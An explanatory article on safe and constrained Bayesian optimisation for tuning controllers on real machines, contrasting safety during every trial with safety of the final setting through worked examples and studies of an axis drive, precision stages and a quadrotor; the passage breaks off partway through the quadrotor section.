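# Safety during learning and safety of the final result when machines and robots are tuned in operation

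## Safe while learning and safe at the end: two different requirements

Most machines and robots have settings that somebody must choose, such as the gains of a motor controller (numbers that fix how strongly it reacts to an error), the feed rate of a grinding wheel or the stride of a walking robot. Engineers can calculate a first guess from a model of the machine, but models leave out friction, wear and much else, so the last part of the work usually happens on the machine itself. In each run, called a trial, the engineer tests one setting and measures what happens, then picks another setting for the next trial.

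Bayesian optimisation, a search algorithm popular in control engineering and robotics, fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model to choose the next trial. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers in which researchers tuned real hardware this way. Researchers first applied it to hardware in 2007, to tune a robot's gait. Typically fewer than ten numbers need tuning, and tens of trials may be enough. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to control the machine by trial and error, typically takes millions of interactions.

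Trials on a real machine can do harm. A bad gain can make a drone oscillate and crash, and a bad temperature setting can ruin a reactor. Engineers therefore put limits on quantities they can measure, and must decide whether those limits apply only to the final setting or also to every setting tried during the search. These requirements differ because a search can break a limit several times before it finds a safe setting.

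### The two definitions

Let x₁, x₂, …, x_T be the settings in the T trials, and let x̂ be the setting that the search returns at the end. Let g(x) be the quantity to be limited, say the machine's vibration at setting x, and let c be the limit. The constraint is g(x) ≤ c, and a trial with g(x) > c is a violation. Because measurements are noisy, safety is usually not certain, so the user accepts a small risk δ, for example 0.01.

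Anytime safety requires that

P( g(x_t) ≤ c for all t = 1, …, T ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Output-only safety requires that

P( g(x̂) ≤ c ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The words "for all t" stand inside the probability, so the bound covers all steps of the search jointly. Anytime safety extends to the final output if the search returns a setting it has tried or one that the same evidence shows to be safe. A safe final output does not imply that every setting tried during the search was safe.

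Each requirement has its own branch of Bayesian optimisation. In their review, Stenger and colleagues define constrained Bayesian optimisation as requiring only the final solution to satisfy the constraint, with violations during the search explicitly permitted. Safe Bayesian optimisation requires every sample to satisfy it as well. They give the example of overshoot, the distance by which a machine goes past its target. A constrained search must deliver a controller whose overshoot stays below some maximum, while a safe search must also keep overshoot below that maximum in every trial. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) uses these terms to make the same distinction for biological production processes.

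The two requirements lead to different rules for selecting the next trial. A common rule in constrained Bayesian optimisation multiplies the improvement expected from a setting by the probability that the setting satisfies the constraint. If one candidate offers an expected improvement of 5 units with a 60% chance of satisfying the constraint, and another offers 1 unit with a 99% chance, the products are 3 and 0.99. The search therefore runs the first candidate and, by design, accepts a 40% risk of a violation. A safe search would have excluded that candidate before comparing improvements.

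The appropriate branch depends on the consequences of a violation. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, distinguish safety constraints, whose violation breaks the equipment or kills someone, from feasibility constraints, which determine whether a solution is of practical use and can be violated without serious consequences. They also allow for a failure budget, a fixed number of violations permitted during a search, which they note is often zero.

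### Seven speed settings

Suppose a machine has seven speed settings, where faster is better. The vibration at settings 1 to 7 is 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 15, and the limit is 10. Settings 1 to 5 are safe, and 5 is the best of them. The engineer does not know the vibration levels in advance, but a trial at any setting measures its vibration exactly.

One natural search starts at the two ends and closes in on the limit. A more careful one runs only settings that the engineer can already certify as safe. Before this search begins, the engineer needs to know one safe setting, called the safe seed, and the most that the vibration can rise from one setting to the next. Here the safe seed is setting 1, and the vibration rises by at most 3 between neighboring settings.

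| Trial | Closing in from both ends | Certified settings only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | setting 1: vibration 2 | setting 1: vibration 2 |
| 2 | setting 7: vibration 15, violation | setting 3: vibration 6 |
| 3 | setting 4: vibration 7 | setting 4: vibration 7 |
| 4 | setting 6: vibration 12, violation | setting 5: vibration 9 |
| 5 | setting 5: vibration 9 | (search has ended) |

The certificates in the right-hand column assume that vibration rises by at most 3 from one setting to the next. A vibration of 2 at setting 1 therefore means at most 5 at setting 2, 8 at setting 3 and 11 at setting 4. The limit is 10, so settings 2 and 3 are certainly safe, but setting 4 might not be. The search runs setting 3 and measures 6, so setting 4 can reach at most 9. It then runs setting 4 and measures 7, so setting 5 can reach at most 10, which the limit just allows. At setting 5 it measures 9. Setting 6 could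 therefore reach 12, so it gets no certificate and the search stops. Kim and colleagues describe the general rule, in which the maximum slope is called the Lipschitz constant. When measurements are noisy, the rule starts from a cautious bound on the measured value.

Both searches return setting 5, so the final output does not reveal that one of them ran the machine over its limit twice. After closing in from both ends, the engineer has seen settings 6 and 7 break the limit and can be sure that 5 is the fastest safe setting. The careful search does not establish this, because it shows only that vibration at setting 6 is 12 or less.

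If the fourth vibration value is 9 instead of 7, the row reads 2, 4, 6, 9, 9, 12, 15. The vibration still rises by no more than 3 per setting, and setting 5 is exactly as safe as before. Closing in from both ends again leads to setting 5, again with two violations. The careful search runs settings 1, 3 and 4. It measures 9 at setting 4, which means the vibration at setting 5 could be as high as 12, so it stops at setting 4. No other certified trial would help, because measurements at settings 1, 2 and 3 cannot bring that bound below 12. The machine stays one speed slower than it could safely run because the search never risked a violation.

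*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) builds this loss into the goal of the search. Its benchmark is the best setting that can be reached from the safe seed, rather than the best safe setting overall. The reachable set starts as the safe seed and grows by adding the settings an algorithm could certify if it knew the constraint to within an error ε on the settings already in the set. This repeats until there are no new settings to add. In the original row of numbers, the set contains settings 1 to 5 if ε is zero. With an error of only half a unit, the certificate for setting 5 fails because 7.5 + 3 is more than 10, so the careful search stops at 4 even in that row.

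The result therefore depends a good deal on the seed, the setting from which the search starts. Berkenkamp and colleagues expect roboticists to get one from a simulation or from experience, and accept that it may perform badly. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which deals with tuning telecommunications antennas, experts can take the seed from current deployment practice. There too, the search can find only the best setting reachable from the seed.

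### Why a small risk per trial is not enough

Real measurements are noisy, so a certificate has some chance of being wrong. Even a 99% chance of safety in each trial can still leave a high risk of a violation over the whole search. If every trial carries an independent 1% risk of a violation, the chance that 100 trials are all safe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one violation is about 63%.

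Hou, Tan and Zhong (2023), in *Probably Anytime-Safe Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, make the same point about algorithms that repeatedly choose bundles of items, such as advertisements to post, under a limit on each bundle's risk. A constant risk δ per step permits roughly δT violations in T steps, so the number grows as long as the search runs. They instead make the risks of the individual steps add up to δ. A total risk of 1% over 100 trials, divided equally, leaves 0.01% per trial. The steps need not be independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality).

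*Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints* (2019) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the points the algorithm visits satisfy the constraints. The proof uses Boole's inequality, which increases the number of measurements needed. At step t the algorithm takes a number of measurements proportional to t(ln t)², because its steps may bring it closer and closer to the limits and it needs increasingly precise estimates of where they lie.

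Guarantees per trial are still in use. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) tuned the controller of a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to keep balanced upright. Their "per-iteration safety" theorem covers one trial at a time, and they set the permitted risk to 10%. They saw no violation in 20 trials. If each trial had carried an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one violation would have been about 88%. The true risk was presumably far lower, because the 10% covers an error in the bounds anywhere on a grid of 10,201 settings, whereas a violation requires a large enough error at the one setting under trial. The absence of violations is good evidence about that pendulum, but the theorem still does not guarantee safety over the whole search.

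### From measurements to a safe set

In the seven-setting example, the certificates came from a known maximum slope. Safe Bayesian optimisation usually gets them from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the unknown quantity at every setting, tried or not. For each setting x, the mean μ(x) is the best prediction and the standard deviation σ(x) is a measure of its uncertainty. The model assumes that similar settings produce similar results, and a function called the kernel determines how quickly the similarity fades with distance between settings. The standard deviation is small close to a trial and returns to the value it had before any data far from all trials.

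The confidence bounds are

μ(x) ± β × σ(x),

where β is a number that sets the degree of caution. The safe set consists of all settings whose upper bound μ(x) + βσ(x) is no higher than the limit c. (Many papers write constraints the other way round, as a quantity that must stay above a threshold, and then the lower bound decides.)

In the speed-setting example, suppose that before the first trial the model predicts a vibration of 8 at every setting, with a standard deviation of 4. With β = 2 the upper bound is 16 everywhere, above the limit of 10, so the safe set is empty. The search needs a safe seed because the model alone can't show that any setting is safe to try first. The engineer runs setting 1 and measures a vibration of 2. For a single exact measurement y, the general formulas reduce to a mean of 8 + r(y − 8) and a standard deviation of 4√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between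 the tried setting and the setting being predicted. Suppose the correlation with setting 1 is 0.946 for setting 2, 0.801 for setting 3 and 0.607 for setting 4, as a common kernel would give with a suitable length scale.

| Setting | Mean | Standard deviation | Upper bound, β = 2 | Upper bound, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 8.0 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 10.7 | 13.9 |

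With β = 2, the safe set is now settings 1, 2 and 3, the same as under the slope rule. Raising β to 3 removes setting 3, so the search has to advance in smaller steps. If the model is right, the probability that the true value at a single given setting lies above the upper bound is about 2.3% for β = 2 and about 0.13% for β = 3.

Those percentages apply to one setting at one moment. A search uses the bounds at every setting and again after every trial, so the risk accumulates once more. To prevent this, β must be large enough that all the bounds hold together. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) states the requirement as a single event that must have probability at least 1 − δ: the unknown function lies between its bounds at all settings and after all trials. If that event occurs, every certificate is correct and no trial can be a violation. The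 risk of any violation during the whole search is therefore at most δ, however long the search lasts.

A standard formula for such a β has two parts. One is a bound on how irregular the unknown function can be. The other grows with the noise, the information that the trials so far could have yielded, and the confidence that the user demands. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with a β of this kind, the probability is at least 1 − δ both that all trials are safe and that the search finds, after a finite number of trials, a setting whose performance is within ε of the best reachable from the seed. Most practitioners set β to 2 or 3 instead, and the proof then often no longer applies.

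### Three readings of "anytime"

"Anytime" has more than one meaning in this literature. Hou and colleagues use it for the requirement defined above, that with probability at least 1 − δ, every choice the algorithm makes is safe.

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) take the term "anytime" in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* from optimisation theory, where an anytime algorithm is one a user can interrupt at any moment and still get a usable answer. They want the policy (the rule by which a controller chooses its actions) to be safe no matter when training stops.

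A search can be unsafe during learning and still return a safe result. If the engineer stops the search that closed in from both ends right after the violation at setting 7, it can still return setting 1, which is safe. Any search that records its best safe setting can be interrupted without danger, even if it tried unsafe settings on the machine earlier. The two meanings of safety also differ in simulation, because a violation there harms nothing.

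The two requirements tend to coincide when the search keeps only one current candidate and must run it on the live system to improve it. Mestres and colleagues' algorithm runs the current policy for a number of episodes, uses them to estimate how performance and safety would change, and then moves to the next policy. A user who stops the search gets the policy that the machine is running or is about to run. If the result must be safe whenever the user stops, every policy run on the machine must be safe. Conversely, if every trial is safe, a user who stops the search can keep the latest setting tried.

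Safety can also mean staying within a limit throughout a single run. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require that the running total of costs never exceeds its budget at any moment, with probability 1. Their example is a car that must not run out of fuel on the way. If the tank holds 50 litres and the route needs 60 before the first filling station, where the driver takes on 30, net consumption after refuelling would be 30 litres. That is within the budget of 50, but the car would run out of fuel before reaching the station. Limits on the expected total do not prevent this either, since "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". McMahan and Zhu prove that policies designed for expected or probable safety can violate such a constraint by any amount. A policy that satisfies it has to keep track of the cost accumulated so far, and computing the best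 one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases.

Risk builds up from step to step as well as from trial to trial. One measure of a policy's risk in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each step is safe. If the risk at each step is one in 100,000, a run of 1,000 steps has a total risk of about 1%, and the total risk over 100 such runs is again about 63%.

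The engineer's choice of g determines whether safety in every trial also means safety at every instant. Tokmak and colleagues limited the largest angle that the pendulum and its arm reached at any time step of a trial, so a trial counted as safe only if every time step was safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using the smallest distance to an obstacle along the robot's whole path. An average would not ensure safety at every instant. If the vibration in the seven-setting example were the mean over a run, the machine could shake at 14 for a few seconds and still count as safe under both definitions because its mean was 9.

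## An axis drive tuned two ways: the same final controller, a different record of violations

A rotational axis drive turns part of a machine to an exact angle, using an electric motor and encoders that measure position and speed. Such drives are common in the semiconductor industry, biomedical engineering and solar technology. *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (König, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of tuning one in simulation. Constrained Bayesian optimisation and a safe algorithm called GoOSE arrived at almost the same controller, but during tuning, constrained Bayesian optimisation broke the limits in more than a quarter of its trials, while GoOSE never did.

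### Three gains, one cost and two limits

The drive's controller has nested loops. The outer loop multiplies the position error by a gain Kp to get a target speed. The next loop turns the speed error into a target torque, using a gain Kv and a time constant Ti. A shorter Ti makes the controller correct persistent errors more strongly. The innermost loop controls the motor current. König and colleagues left that loop unchanged, so a setting x consists of Kp, Kv and Ti. Higher gains make the drive follow its target more closely, but gains that are too high make it vibrate.

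The cost is the average position error over a run,

f(x) = (1/N) × (|p₁| + |p₂| + … + |p_N|),

where p_i is the difference between the actual and the desired angle at the i-th of N measurements, in thousandths of a degree. Two limits apply to every trial. One concerns vibration: a Fourier transform splits the torque signal into its frequencies, and the largest component within a fixed band must stay below a threshold. The other concerns the largest position error at any moment of the run.

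Both searches began from the same safe seed, with Kp = 15, Kv = 0.05 and Ti = 3. König and colleagues say such a seed is easy to find by designing a cautious controller for a simple physical model of the machine.

### How constrained Bayesian optimisation chooses a trial

Constrained Bayesian optimisation fits one Gaussian process to the cost and one to each limited quantity. *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (Khosravi, König and colleagues, 2020) had described the version used in this comparison. After each trial, the algorithm updates the models, scores every setting and runs the highest-scoring one. It stops when the best score has stayed low for several trials in a row.

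The score starts from the expected improvement. Let f⁺ be the lowest cost measured so far at a setting within the limits, and let μ(x) and σ(x) be the predicted cost of setting x and the standard deviation of that prediction. *Convergence Rates of Constrained Expected Improvement* (2025) gives the formula

EI(x) = (f⁺ − μ(x)) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), with z = (f⁺ − μ(x)) / σ(x).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z, and φ(z) is its density at z. A setting scores well if its predicted cost is low or if the prediction is so uncertain that the cost might be low.

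As described in the previous section, the algorithm multiplies this figure by the probability that the setting satisfies the constraint g(x) ≤ c:

CEI(x) = EI(x) × Φ( (c − μ_g(x)) / σ_g(x) ),

where μ_g and σ_g come from the model of the limited quantity. The drive has two limits. For such cases, *A Constrained Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization Method* (2025) multiplies the separate probabilities, which assumes that the constraints are independent given the data.

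Suppose the best cost so far is 2.0, the only limit is a vibration of 10, and two settings are left to choose from. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 1.9 ± 0.1 | 1.4 ± 0.3 |
| Expected improvement | 0.108 | 0.603 |
| Predicted vibration | 7 ± 1 | 11 ± 2 |
| Probability of staying within the limit | 99.9% | 30.9% |
| Product | 0.108 | 0.186 |

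The algorithm runs setting B, although the model gives it a 69% chance of breaking the limit. It would choose A only if B's chance of staying within the limit fell below 18%. A safe search that uses upper bounds with β = 3 would choose A, because A's bound is 7 + 3 × 1 = 10, just within the limit, while B's is 17.

A violation also provides information. If setting B turns out to vibrate at 13, the model predicts more vibration for similar settings, their scores fall, and the search moves to different ones.

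### How GoOSE chooses a trial

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration) as an add-on to search algorithms that don't account for safety. An ordinary optimiser suggests a setting, and GoOSE determines whether the machine may run it yet.

GoOSE works with two sets. The pessimistic set is the safe set as defined earlier. The optimistic set contains the settings that might still prove safe if further safe trials turned out as well as the data allow. The optimiser may choose from the optimistic set, but the machine runs only settings from the pessimistic one. In König and colleagues' version, one round proceeds as follows:

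1. GoOSE computes the safe set from the current models. On its edge, it picks out the settings whose vibration or peak error is still uncertain by more than a tolerance ε.
2. The optimiser suggests the setting x* with the lowest plausible cost, measured by the lower confidence bound.
3. If that cost is hardly better than the best one already measured, the search stops and the drive keeps its best controller.
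4. If x* is in the safe set, the drive runs it.
5. If x* is not in the safe set, the drive runs expanders, starting with the one closest to x*. This continues until x* enters the safe set or no useful expander remains. In the latter case the optimiser has to make another suggestion.

A setting x on the edge of the safe set counts as a useful expander for x* if

l(x) + L × d(x, x*) + ε ≤ c,

where l(x) is the lower bound on the limited quantity at x, L is its slope and d is the distance between the two settings. The condition says that x* could receive a certificate if the trial at x came out as low as the model considers possible. If even that would not be enough, the trial is not worth running for the sake of x*.

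The seven speed settings from the previous section, with their limit of 10, can serve as an example if we assume that vibration is never negative, that it differs by at most 3 between neighboring settings, and that ε is zero. After the trial at setting 1, the vibration at setting 3 could be anything from 0 to 8. If it were 0, setting 6 could reach at most 9, so setting 6 is in the optimistic set. Setting 7 could reach 12, so it is excluded. Faster is better, so the optimiser suggests setting 6.

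Instead of running the suggested setting, the machine runs settings 3, 4 and 5 in turn, as the careful search did. After these trials the value at setting 6 could still be as high as 12, and no remaining safe trial could lower that bound, so GoOSE discards the suggestion. The optimiser is left with setting 5, which the machine has already run, and the search ends without a violation.

GoOSE saves trials when the best setting lies well inside the safe set. If the goal were accuracy instead of speed, and the cost model predicted that setting 2 was best, the machine could run setting 2 at once and never approach the limit. SafeOpt, an earlier safe algorithm, uses trials to enlarge the safe set even where this does not help find a better setting.

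Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, GoOSE makes only safe choices if the maximum slope is known and the confidence bounds are wide enough. König and colleagues did not know the slope, so they estimated it from the Gaussian process, and they fixed β at 3 because that value had been enough in earlier applications. The evidence of safety for the drive is therefore mostly experimental.

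### Ten simulated runs

For the comparison, König and colleagues simulated the drive with a model whose inertia, friction and magnetic irregularities they had estimated from measurements. They added random noise to the torque and ran each algorithm ten times. They also tested a grid of 550 settings to find the true optimum.

| | GoOSE | Constrained Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the final controller | 1.25 | 1.25 |
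| Final Kp, Kv, Ti | 50, 0.10, 1 | 50, 0.09, 1 |
| Median number of trials to convergence | 35.5 | 18 |
| Violations | 0 | 5 |

Constrained Bayesian optimisation had five violations in 18 trials (27.8%), some of which took the simulated drive far beyond the limit for acceptable vibration. As with the seven speed settings, these violations cannot be seen from the final controllers. Under the output-only requirement, constrained Bayesian optimisation is the better method here because it finds the same controller in half the trials. Under anytime safety it fails, and avoiding its five violations takes about 17 more trials.

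König and colleagues compared the two methods only in simulation. On the real drive they ran only GoOSE, so they did not test how constrained Bayesian optimisation would affect the hardware. Ten runs are also a small sample for a claim about safety. If each GoOSE run had a 25% chance of containing a violation, ten runs in a row without one would still occur about 6% of the time.

The permitted ranges of the gains also influenced the result. Kp could vary from 5 to 50 and Ti from 1 to 10, and both searches ended at the top of one range and the bottom of the other. (The paper gives the range of Kv as 0.1 to 0.11, presumably a misprint for 0.01 to 0.11, since the starting value of 0.05 lies outside the printed range.) König and colleagues say that a narrower range would limit the violations of constrained Bayesian optimisation as long as the machine stays the same, but that this is not possible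 in adaptive control, where the controller has to follow changes in the machine.

Khosravi and colleagues had narrowed the range in this way in 2020, on a linear axis of a real grinding machine. They deliberately drove the machine into vibration, raising each of two gains in turn until the vibration crossed a threshold, which took 26 runs. They then restricted the search to gains of at most 75% of those critical values. Within that range, 15 initial runs and five trials chosen by the algorithm were enough.

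Their own simulation of that axis ranked safe and constrained search differently. In 50 trials, constrained Bayesian optimisation had a median of one violation, while SafeOpt had five when its model's parameters came from the initial data. With more cautious parameters, SafeOpt had none, but its final cost was about 6% higher than that of the constrained search. Khosravi and colleagues explain that the best setting lay far from the limit, so the constrained search seldom needed to go near it, whereas SafeOpt kept testing the edge of its safe set in order to expand it. On the rotational drive, the constrained search went far past the limit. How often a constrained search breaks a limit depends on where the good settings lie, and a safe search can also break one if its model is wrong.

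### Changing load and friction

The main purpose of König and colleagues' version of GoOSE was to keep tuning a machine while its load or friction changes. A controller that is safe with a heavy load may shake the drive with a light one, so the safe set itself changes. To deal with this, they introduced a task parameter τ, a number that describes the current conditions. The Gaussian process predicts cost, vibration and peak error from the setting and τ together, with the kernel

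k((x, τ), (x′, τ′)) = k_τ(τ, τ′) × k(x, x′).

The factor k_τ is 1 when conditions are the same and shrinks as they become more different, so measurements from other conditions count for less. The safe seed must contain at least one safe controller for every condition that may occur. König and colleagues used the cautious starting controller for every condition.

In the first simulated experiment, the drive's moment of inertia doubled after 100 trials, as it would under a heavier load, and returned to its original value after another 100. The estimate of τ came from the noise in the speed signal, which is weaker when the load is heavy. It averaged about 1.83 at first and 1.5 under the heavier load. With the chosen length scale, the results of one controller under the two loads have a correlation of about 0.80. By the formula in the previous section, even an exact measurement under the old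 load then leaves the prediction for the new one with about 60% of the uncertainty it had before any data. Many certificates therefore lapse when the load changes, but the search can still use the earlier measurements.

GoOSE adapted Kp and Kv to the heavier load within a few trials. When the original load returned, it found a good controller immediately. In ten repetitions, the costs matched the lowest on the grid for each load, and no trial violated either limit.

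In the second simulated experiment, friction increased gradually, with the damping of the rotation rising by 0.1% of its initial value per trial, or 30% over 300 trials. Here τ was time, and the kernel gave each measurement slightly less weight with every trial that followed. After 200 trials the correlation was still 0.99, which restores about 14% of the original uncertainty. The search became slower because old data kept losing value, and on average it met its stopping rule in only 74 of the 300 trials. There were again no violations.

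In one experiment on the real drive, König and colleagues changed the feed-forward gain, a part of the controller that acts on the planned movement before any error appears, rather than the load. They switched the gain four times, to values between 0.9 and 1.1, and ran 50 trials at each value. They passed each value to the algorithm as τ. At the original value of 1, the search had not converged after 50 trials. At the last value it converged after 16, because it could use the earlier data.

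In the other hardware experiment, König and colleagues increased the friction by wrapping elastic bands around the axis and fixing them to the frame. The algorithm used the average torque to estimate the change. The cost rose at first, then returned close to its earlier level within ten trials. When they removed the bands, the algorithm adapted almost instantly. Neither hardware experiment produced a violation.

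Such an estimate can be out of date, because the algorithm updates τ only after a trial, using measurements from that trial. If the load or friction changes between two trials, the next one still runs with a controller chosen for the old conditions. No such trial broke a limit in the experiments, but the certificate for these trials applies to the machine as it was before the change.

### The same experiments without information about the change

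To find out how much the task parameter contributes, König and colleagues repeated three of the experiments without it. They kept the algorithm, its bounds and its safe seed the same, but the model now treated all measurements as coming from one unchanging machine.

With the changing load, the first 100 trials went as before. After the inertia doubled, the algorithm correctly classified more aggressive controllers as safe. When the inertia returned to its first value, those controllers were no longer safe, but the algorithm still classified them as safe. The model also now contained results for the same controllers that differed too much to be treated as measurement noise, and its confidence intervals deteriorated. The search violated both limits several times.

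Gradual change led to the same kind of failure. As the damping rose, the drive became less tolerant of aggressive controllers, and the algorithm kept using settings that were no longer safe. König and colleagues had kept another adaptive feature in this experiment, which compared new results only with the best of the last 30 trials. This did not prevent the failure, because the Gaussian process still gave old and new data the same weight.

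They repeated the experiment on the real drive, varying the feed-forward gain, which hardly affects which controllers are stable but strongly affects which one is best. Vibration mostly stayed within its limit, but the peak position error did not. The search returned Kp = 25, Kv = 0.07 and Ti = 3 for all five values of the gain, because no later controller outperformed the best one from the first stage. Here the lack of information made the final controller worse, as well as the trials.

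Together with the zero in the earlier table, these repetitions show that GoOSE avoided violations when its model matched the machine. In the adaptive runs, this depended on a measurable signal that tracked the relevant change. Engineers therefore need to know in advance what may change and how to detect it. If a loose screw or a worn bearing did not affect τ, the same problem would arise as in the repeated experiments.

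### Later tuning of precision motion systems

Members of the group later tuned a linear positioning stage of a type used in semiconductor production, with encoders of nanometre precision. In *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023) tuned four gains on the real stage and compared GoOSE with a new version of SafeOpt that needs no grid of candidate settings. The comparison also included the manufacturer's automatic tuner.

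| Method | Average position error (scaled) | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt without a grid | 23.3 | 37 minutes |
| GoOSE | 31.7 | 18 minutes |
| Manufacturer's automatic tuner | 52.6 | 2 minutes |

The new version of SafeOpt had an error about 26% lower than GoOSE's. Zagorowska and colleagues attribute this to SafeOpt's use of expanders, which took the search through a larger part of the range. GoOSE tests the edge of the safe set only where a suggestion requires it, so it can miss better settings further away. The experiment measured accuracy and computing time but did not compare violations.

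GoOSE also needed more computing time with every trial, which is a problem for a machine that has to keep working. In *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems*, König, Krishnadas and colleagues (2024) removed the search for expanders. They chose the model's initial assumptions so that every untested setting counts as unsafe but possibly better than anything measured so far. The lowest plausible cost within the safe set then tends to lie near the set's edge, so the search expands the set without separate trials for that purpose. If the model cannot certify any setting as safe under the current conditions, the machine falls back on the safe seed.

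They tested this version on the same type of stage with a payload that alternated between 0.4 and 2 kilograms every 15 trials. After three payload changes, the search found the best controller almost at once. The time per trial stayed about the same over 135 trials, while the earlier version's kept growing.

In a further experiment, König, Krishnadas and colleagues also varied the length of the movement. For comparison, they measured a grid of 1,900 combinations of gains, movement lengths and payloads, selected the best controller within the vibration limit for each measured condition, and interpolated between them. The interpolated controllers often exceeded the limit. For a movement of 6 millimetres, between the measured lengths of 5 and 10, the stage became unstable and triggered its automatic emergency stop. The controllers selected by GoOSE and those of the built-in tuner stayed within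 the limit under all conditions shown.

This last result concerns the controllers that each method finally selected, so it is evidence of output-only safety and weaker evidence about the safety of the earlier trials. The algorithm's design allows for error. It alternates between an active phase, in which it learns, and a passive phase, in which it uses the best controller found so far. A violation in the passive phase is one of the events that restart learning.

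Few other hardware studies have tested safe search on a machine that changes over time. Of the 110 papers that Stenger and colleagues reviewed in 2026, 57 used plain Bayesian optimisation, 10 dealt with unknown constraints and 16 with safe exploration. They classed only two of those 16 as also dealing with problems that vary over time, one with a precision motion system and one with a quadrotor. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a survey from October 2026, still lists safety during controller tuning as an important research direction, along with detecting changes in a system and retuning its controller in response.

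## A quadrotor controller tuned in flight: how a search keeps each trial safe

A quadrotor is a drone with four rotors. An unstable controller can make it crash, so a single violation of the safety limit may end the search. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned the controller of a real quadrotor in 30 flights without breaking the limit they had set. This was the first use of safe Bayesian optimisation on a real robot. They modified SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) had tested on movie recommendations and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*.

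### Two gains and a limit on performance

The drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, has built-in software that carries out a requested tilt angle. The researchers had no model of that software. Their own controller calculated the angle u from

u = k₁(x − r) + k₂v,

where x is the drone's position along one axis, r is the target position and v is the velocity. The gain k₁ determines how strongly the drone reacts to a position error, and k₂ damps the movement. These were the two gains to be tuned.

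In each trial the target moved by one metre, and the researchers recorded the next five seconds of flight. They measured performance by a weighted sum of the squares of the position error, velocity, tilt, rate of rotation and control input, where a lower sum meant higher performance.

Both gains could range from −0.6 to 0.1, on a grid of 10,000 combinations. The researchers deliberately included positive gains, which certainly lead to crashes. The safe seed was k₁ = k₂ = −0.4, a stable controller that performed poorly. Lowering the gains further makes the drone unstable, so the search could reach unsafe gains in either direction.

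The only limit was a minimum performance, on the reasoning that an unstable drone performs much worse over a long enough trial. The threshold has to lie somewhat below the performance of the seed, or the search cannot start. In the earlier example with seven speed settings, setting 1 vibrates at 2 and its neighbor could reach 5. If the limit were 2 instead of 10, setting 1 would be safe but could never help to certify another setting. Berkenkamp and colleagues chose a margin of 5% of the seed's cost. (As printed, their formula puts the threshold slightly above the seed's performance, presumably because of a sign error, since the aim was to avoid controllers significantly worse than the seed.)

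### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt uses Gaussian processes to model the performance f and every limited quantity g. After each trial, the models give a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each quantity at each setting. If higher performance is better and g must not exceed c, one round consists of these steps:

1. Compute the safe set, which contains the seed and all settings with u_g(x) ≤ c for every limit.
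2. Find the possible optima. These are the safe settings whose upper bound on performance is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set.
3. Find the expanders, the safe settings where a favorable result could certify a setting outside the safe set.
4. Among the possible optima and expanders, run the setting with the widest interval u − l for any of the modelled quantities.
5. Add the measurements to the models and start again.

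The search ends when all the intervals compared in step 4 are narrow enough, or when the user stops it. It returns the safe setting with the highest lower bound on performance.

For step 3, the original algorithm applies much the same test as GoOSE, l_g(x) + L × d(x, x′) ≤ c, but x′ can be any setting outside the safe set. Engineers seldom know the maximum slope L, so Berkenkamp and colleagues used the Gaussian process instead. They added an imaginary measurement at x to the model, equal to the most favorable value within the bounds, and checked whether any new setting then counted as safe.

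In this example, settings A to E lie in a row, and all except E are certified as safe. The vibration limit is 10, and vibration changes by at most 3 from one setting to the next.

| Setting | Bounds on performance | Bounds on vibration | Possible optimum | Expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 to 3.0 | 2.0 to 3.0 | no | no |
| B | 4.8 to 6.0 | 3.0 to 4.5 | yes | no |
| C | 5.0 to 5.8 | 4.5 to 6.0 | yes | no |
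| D | 3.0 to 4.5 | 5.0 to 9.0 | no | yes |

The best lower bound on performance is 5.0, at C. Setting B might beat it, but D cannot. However, if the vibration at D turned out to be 5, the vibration at E could be at most 8, and E would become safe to try. The vibration interval at D is 4 units wide, the widest in the table, so SafeOpt runs D next, solely to find out where the limit lies.

Step 1 excludes E however well it might perform, whereas a constrained search might run it at once.

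Performance and vibration have different units, so the choice in step 4 depends on how the user scales them. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest scaling each interval by how much that quantity varies under the initial model.

### Thirty flights

How far one flight could extend the safe set depended on the kernel. Berkenkamp and colleagues chose a length scale of 0.05 for both gains. With their kernel, the results of two settings have a correlation of about 0.48 if one gain differs by 0.05, and about 0.14 if it differs by 0.1. Each gain had a range of 0.7, so a single flight gave information about only a small part of the grid.

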